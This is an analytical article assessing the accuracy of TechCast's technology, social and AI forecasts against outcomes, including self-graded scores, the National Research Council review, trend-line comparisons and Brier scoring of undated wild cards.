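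Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the two groups did about equally well overall. That result combines all 38 questions, so it doesn't show which group was better on AI. It does suggest that, at least over three years, people who know a subject forecast it no better than people with good forecasting records. TechCast describes its panel members as experts, and it could also score them individually and give more weight to those with the best records.

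### Grading one's own forecasts

A forecaster's accuracy score can depend heavily on who does the grading. One example is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose prediction appeared in TechCast's briefing on AI. He has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. According to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, 115 of the 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The 86% figure counts both groups as accurate.

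Dan Luu, who writes about technology, checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis cited, using an archived copy from the time of Diamandis's article. Luu scored their accuracy at 7%.

Some of the gap may come from the choice of predictions, since the Wikipedia list may not match Kurzweil's own 147. Luu graded alone and is plainly a sceptic, so the 7% isn't a neutral measurement. Even so, the two scores are so far apart that neither is much use unless readers can see the list of predictions and the grade for each.

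Scoring only the latest date would also make Kurzweil's lifespan forecasts look more accurate than they are. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medical progress would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than his original deadline.

A high score doesn't prove much skill. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mainly because Caplan made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones. A panel could also score highly by forecasting only technologies that were already selling well.

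Japan's 70% is also partly self-graded, because the panels that graded the old surveys belonged to the same national foresight programme. But the programme published its partial successes separately, so readers can exclude them. Counting "partly realised" as a miss lowers the fifth survey's result after about 20 years from 68% to 10%.

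## What outside checks of TechCast itself show

TechCast gives no such breakdown for its own accuracy figures, so outsiders can't recalculate them. Outsiders can still review its method or compare individual forecasts with what happened.

The best-known review of TechCast's method is the National Research Council's. The committee examined three forecasting systems, but it didn't choose them by ranking all the systems available. However, Halal wrote in his article on technology strategy that the National Academies had cited TechCast as "one of the three best systems in the world".

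The committee looked for systems that covered many areas of technology and consulted many experts. It also needed access to each system and a meeting with a senior staff member. The review's sponsor asked for one of the three, the Institute for the Future's X2. The committee added TechCast and Delta Scan, a British government project, to compare different approaches. TechCast's selection therefore meant that the committee found it worth studying, not that it had judged TechCast better than its rivals. AFCEA's briefing makes the safer claim that the National Academies cited TechCast.

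The committee liked TechCast's simplicity. The system needed few resources and its output was clear. Its administrators kept the experts engaged by asking them new questions often, and participation was good. TechCast also asked its experts for dates, which the committee thought X2 should do too.

Many of the committee's criticisms concerned what TechCast didn't disclose. Its administrators didn't explain how they screened and analysed topics. The committee also couldn't tell how people qualified for the panel, whose make-up strongly influences the forecasts. Nor did TechCast publish signposts, the intermediate events that show whether a technology is on course. For a technology due in 2020, a signpost might be 5% adoption by 2012. Without signposts, a reader may not learn that a forecast is wrong until its date arrives.

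The committee rated each system on six attributes of an ideal system. TechCast got "partially meets" on five and "limited" on its tools for processing data, the same marks as X2. The committee rated all three systems "partially meets" overall and called its evaluations preliminary.

The committee judged TechCast's design and didn't compare its forecasts with outcomes, so these ratings don't measure accuracy. The committee could have checked at least one forecast, because the panel's e-commerce forecast for 2004 was already five years overdue when Halal addressed the committee in August 2009.

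### Technology forecasts that have come due

To check a forecast, we need a date, a numerical threshold and a statistic to compare it with. Halal's 2006 article *Technology's Promise* and his 2016 slides contain several forecasts we can check this way. In the tables below, we count a forecast as correct if the event happened within TechCast's own range of dates, or within three years of the forecast date if TechCast gave no range. The internet statistics come from ITU (2018) and other releases by ITU, the UN's agency for information and communication technologies. The remaining outcomes are rounded.

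| Source and date | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halal, 2006 | 30% of the world has access to telephones, TV, the internet and other IT by 2016 | Internet use alone passed 30% around 2010 | Missed: about six years early |
| Halal, 2006 | Hybrid cars reach 30% adoption by 2012–2018 | Under 10% of new cars in 2018 | Missed |
| Halal, 2006 | 30% of global energy comes from alternative sources by 2020, ±5 years | About a fifth in the mid-2020s | Missed |
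| Halal, 2006 | Hypersonic planes make 30% of long flights by 2020 | No hypersonic airliner in service by 2023 | Missed |
| Halal, 2016 | Half the world is on the internet by 2019, ±2 years | 51.2% at the end of 2018 | Succeeded |

The 2016 internet forecast is a clear success. The outcome was still open when Halal presented it in May, since ITU (2016) reported that July that 3.9 billion people, more than half the world, were not using the internet. But the threshold was close, as ITU put internet use at 43% in 2015. Forecasting three years ahead is also much easier than forecasting ten years ahead, the horizon for which TechCast claims its +1/-3 accuracy.

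The 2006 forecast of access to IT was made ten years ahead. It was right if "by 2016" is read as a deadline, because 43% of people were already online in 2015. But TechCast describes its dates as most likely years, and as a most likely year 2016 was about six years too late. A straight line between ITU's figures for 2000 (6.5%) and 2015 (43%) crosses the forecast's 30% threshold around 2010. The forecast also counted telephones and television, so the world probably passed the threshold even earlier. A company that waited until 2016 to sell to these customers would have missed much of the market's growth.

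In the other three misses, TechCast instead expected change too soon. In the strategy article, Halal widened the hybrid forecast to "green autos", including electric and fuel-cell cars, and expected them to become mainstream about 2013–2018. Even this wider forecast was too early. Together, these cars probably reached 30% of new sales only in the mid-2020s, and they are still far below 30% of the cars on the road.

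Halal's alternative energy forecast was repeatable but wrong. In 2006 he gave a date of 2020, and several years later, in the strategy article, he still expected alternative energy about 2020.

The forecast date for fuel-cell cars changed much more. The panel moved it from 2016 to 2010, and Halal's 2006 article then put the cars a few years after hybrids, which suggests the late 2010s or early 2020s. His 2016 chart still listed them as a future technology, and in late 2026 they make up a tiny share of car sales, so the revision to 2010 made the forecast less accurate.

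TechCast also expected a Moon base and people on Mars around 2025. Neither has happened, but a three-year margin runs to the end of 2028, so the table omits both forecasts.

### Social and economic forecasts

Halal's slides list 12 social trends due by 2021. Several set a threshold but give no obvious way to tell whether it has been met, such as "Privacy Dying" in 50% of nations by 2020. Three can be compared with standard statistics.

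| Source and date | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halal, 2016 | Services provide 50% of employment by 2020 | About 50% worldwide around 2019 | Probably succeeded |
| Halal, 2016 | 60% of people live in cities by 2020 | About 56% in 2020, and still below 60% in 2023 | Missed |
| Halal and colleagues, 2016 | Unemployment rises to 10% in OECD nations by 2021, ±3 years | About 6% in 2021, after an annual peak of about 7% in 2020 | Missed |

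The slides don't specify where services would reach 50%, but rich countries had passed that level long before, so the forecast presumably meant the world. Services already made up close to half of world employment in 2016, so this forecast, like the internet one, needed only a small further rise to come true.

The unemployment forecast covered the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and failed even though a pandemic hit midway through its seven-year window. TechCast's experts were 61% confident in it. If that figure was a probability, such forecasts should fail 39% of the time, so one miss is weak evidence against it. We would need the outcomes of many forecasts made with similar confidence to tell whether the figure was justified.

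Halal's forecast of a global economic upturn about 2015 can't go in the table because it has no threshold. In his 2013 paper, he expected a new upcycle to begin then and the world economy to reach "an advanced stage of development" about 2020. World growth stayed at roughly 3% a year for most of the 2010s, which doesn't look like the start of a boom. Yet in December 2016 Halal wrote that the economy had entered a new 35-year growth cycle about 2015, as though the forecast had come true.

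Halal's proposed 35-year cycle makes the claim even harder to test. He based it on the US stock market, where booms started about 1945 and 1980, so the next was due in 2015. But he also said the 2008 crisis ended the cycle that began in 1980, which makes that cycle 28 years long. And if a new cycle did start in 2015, a weak first decade wouldn't disprove it, since the cycle would last until 2050.

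The eight forecasts in these tables are a small, non-random sample. They come from three publications and over-represent forecasts with clear thresholds and familiar statistics. TechCast has covered about 70 technologies at a time, and its results on the others could be better or worse. An overall percentage from these eight would therefore be a poor measure of its accuracy.

### Would a trend line have done as well?

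A straight-line projection was slightly more accurate than the panel's 2016 internet forecast. Internet use grew by 36.5 percentage points between 2000 and 2015, or about 2.4 points a year. At that pace, it would rise from 43% in 2015 to 50% in (50 − 43) / 2.4, or about 2.9 years, which is 2018, while TechCast forecast 2019.

A straight-line projection would also have improved on the 2006 forecast. ITU puts internet use in 2005 at 51.3% in developed countries and 7.7% in developing ones. Developed countries had nearly a fifth of the world's population, so about 16% of the world was online. Use had grown from 6.5% in 2000, or 1.9 points a year, and at that rate it would have reached 30% around 2012. That date is about two years too late, compared with six for TechCast's. But these are ITU's later figures, and a forecaster in 2006 would have had rougher ones.

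The social forecasts show a similar pattern. Halal and colleagues reported that average OECD unemployment had fallen from 8.3% in 2010 to 7.3% in 2014. Extending that trend to 2021 gives about 5.5%, much closer to the outcome than 10%. The urban share of the world's population had been rising by less than half a percentage point a year, so it would have needed to rise more than twice as fast to get from about 54% in 2015 to 60% by 2020.

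Trend lines can also be badly wrong. In 2006 Halal wrote that alternative sources supplied 17% of the world's energy and were growing by 30% a year. Applying that growth rate to the whole 17% would put alternatives above 30% by 2009, a far worse forecast than TechCast's 2020. The 30% growth rate probably described wind and solar power, which were a small part of the total. Picking a successful trend line is also easy once the outcome is known, and a technology not yet on sale has no adoption trend to extend.

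TechCast sometimes makes the comparison itself. In AFCEA's briefing, TechCast fitted an S-curve (slow growth, then fast growth, then levelling off) to data on mobile and wireless technology. The curve reached 50% adoption by 2019, but TechCast's experts expected a later date, so TechCast chose about 2023 as a compromise. If 2023 is the midpoint, the experts expected about 2027.

The curve was probably closer. ITU counted 69.3 mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people in 2018. This doesn't prove that half the world had adopted the technology by then, because some people have more than one subscription and TechCast doesn't specify whose adoption it was measuring. But subscriptions had reached 99 per 100 people by 2025, when 74% of the world was online, according to ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025). An expert estimate of 2027 looks much too late, and averaging it with the curve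 probably made the published forecast worse.

### The AI forecast

TechCast forecast that weak AI would replace routine knowledge work about 2025, give or take six years. That range runs from 2019 to 2031, so as of late 2026 the forecast may already have come true, but it can't be judged wrong until after 2031.

AFCEA's 2021 briefing gives two dates for what seems to be the same development. Its overview says that weak AI able to automate routine tasks should enter the mainstream about 2025. A later page forecasts 30% adoption by about 2027, give or take three years. TechCast normally defines the mainstream as 30% adoption, so it is unclear which date to score.

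The general direction of the forecast was right. By late 2026, AI systems can do a great deal of routine office work, including drafting, summarising and programming. Whether they have *replaced* 30% of it depends on what that word means:

- **AI could do the work.** On this reading, the forecast was close to true when TechCast made it. Halal and colleagues cited a McKinsey study which found that existing technology could automate at least 30% of the activities in about 60% of occupations.
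- **AI actually does the work.** This may be true in some occupations, but it is hard to measure.
- **The jobs have gone.** This is the hardest standard to meet, and there is little sign that AI has eliminated jobs on this scale.

Halal and colleagues did not keep these meanings separate. Their forecast was about routine knowledge *work*, but they labelled it a "30 Percent Decrease" and listed it under routine *jobs*, which included factory workers and truck drivers. They estimated that such jobs made up 35% of employment in OECD countries, so losing 30% of them would eliminate about one job in ten.

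A loss of that size might not show in total employment if new jobs replaced the old ones. One forecast on the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a page about AI and work on the forecasting site Metaculus, has overall US employment 1% higher by 2027 and 0.5% lower by 2030. The forecaster expects the effects on jobs to lag because the technology has limitations and employers adopt it slowly. The forecast illustrates how AI could become capable of routine work years before the jobs disappear, though it is not evidence of what has happened.

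TechCast's survey of jobs in 2030 will offer a better test. On average, the experts surveyed expected routine jobs to fall from 35% of OECD employment in 2012 to 17% in 2030. In the United States, the share fell from 56% in 1982 to 44% in 2012, or 0.4 points a year. If the OECD share fell at the same rate, it would be about 28% in 2030. The two forecasts are 11 points apart, so the actual share should be clearly closer to one of them if statisticians classify the jobs in the same way.

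A forecast of human-level AI by 2040, which some readers may also credit to TechCast, shouldn't count for or against its panel without evidence that the experts voted on it. Halal's 2016 slides list that date among the background data, but label the forecast for weak AI as TechCast's. The 2021 briefing attributes 2040 to unnamed "estimates", although its overview also puts the date under a heading that begins "Forecast".

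Dates in TechCast's background data can also move later. Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 computer with a brain's power moved from 2020 in TechCast's 2016 materials to about 2025 in its 2021 materials, so it was about four years away both times.

### Wild cards without dates

Halal's slides also give probabilities, but no time frames, for 22 "wild cards", surprising events with large effects. These include a 9% chance of nuclear war, a 16% chance of a global pandemic and a 51% chance of the "singularity", which usually means runaway technological progress driven by AI.

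Covid-19 became a pandemic less than four years later, but we can't tell whether 16% was a good estimate. If it was the chance in any one year, a pandemic by 2020 would be unsurprising, and the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 1 − 0.84³⁰, or 99.5%. If it was the chance over the whole 30 years, the annual chance would be only about 0.6%, and a pandemic by 2020 would be quite unlikely.

If the forecasts had a deadline, their probabilities could be scored together. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. With a 2030 deadline, the pandemic forecast would score (0.16 − 1)², or 0.71, and the nuclear war forecast would score 0.09², or 0.008, if no such war occurred by then. The average over all 22 forecasts would be more informative than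 either score alone.

The slide after the wild cards presents a scenario for 2020–2030 that draws on them, so 2030 may be the deadline Halal had in mind. Some of the events would still need definitions. For example, the slides give "Cyber Attack" a 34% chance, but cyberattacks were already common in 2016.
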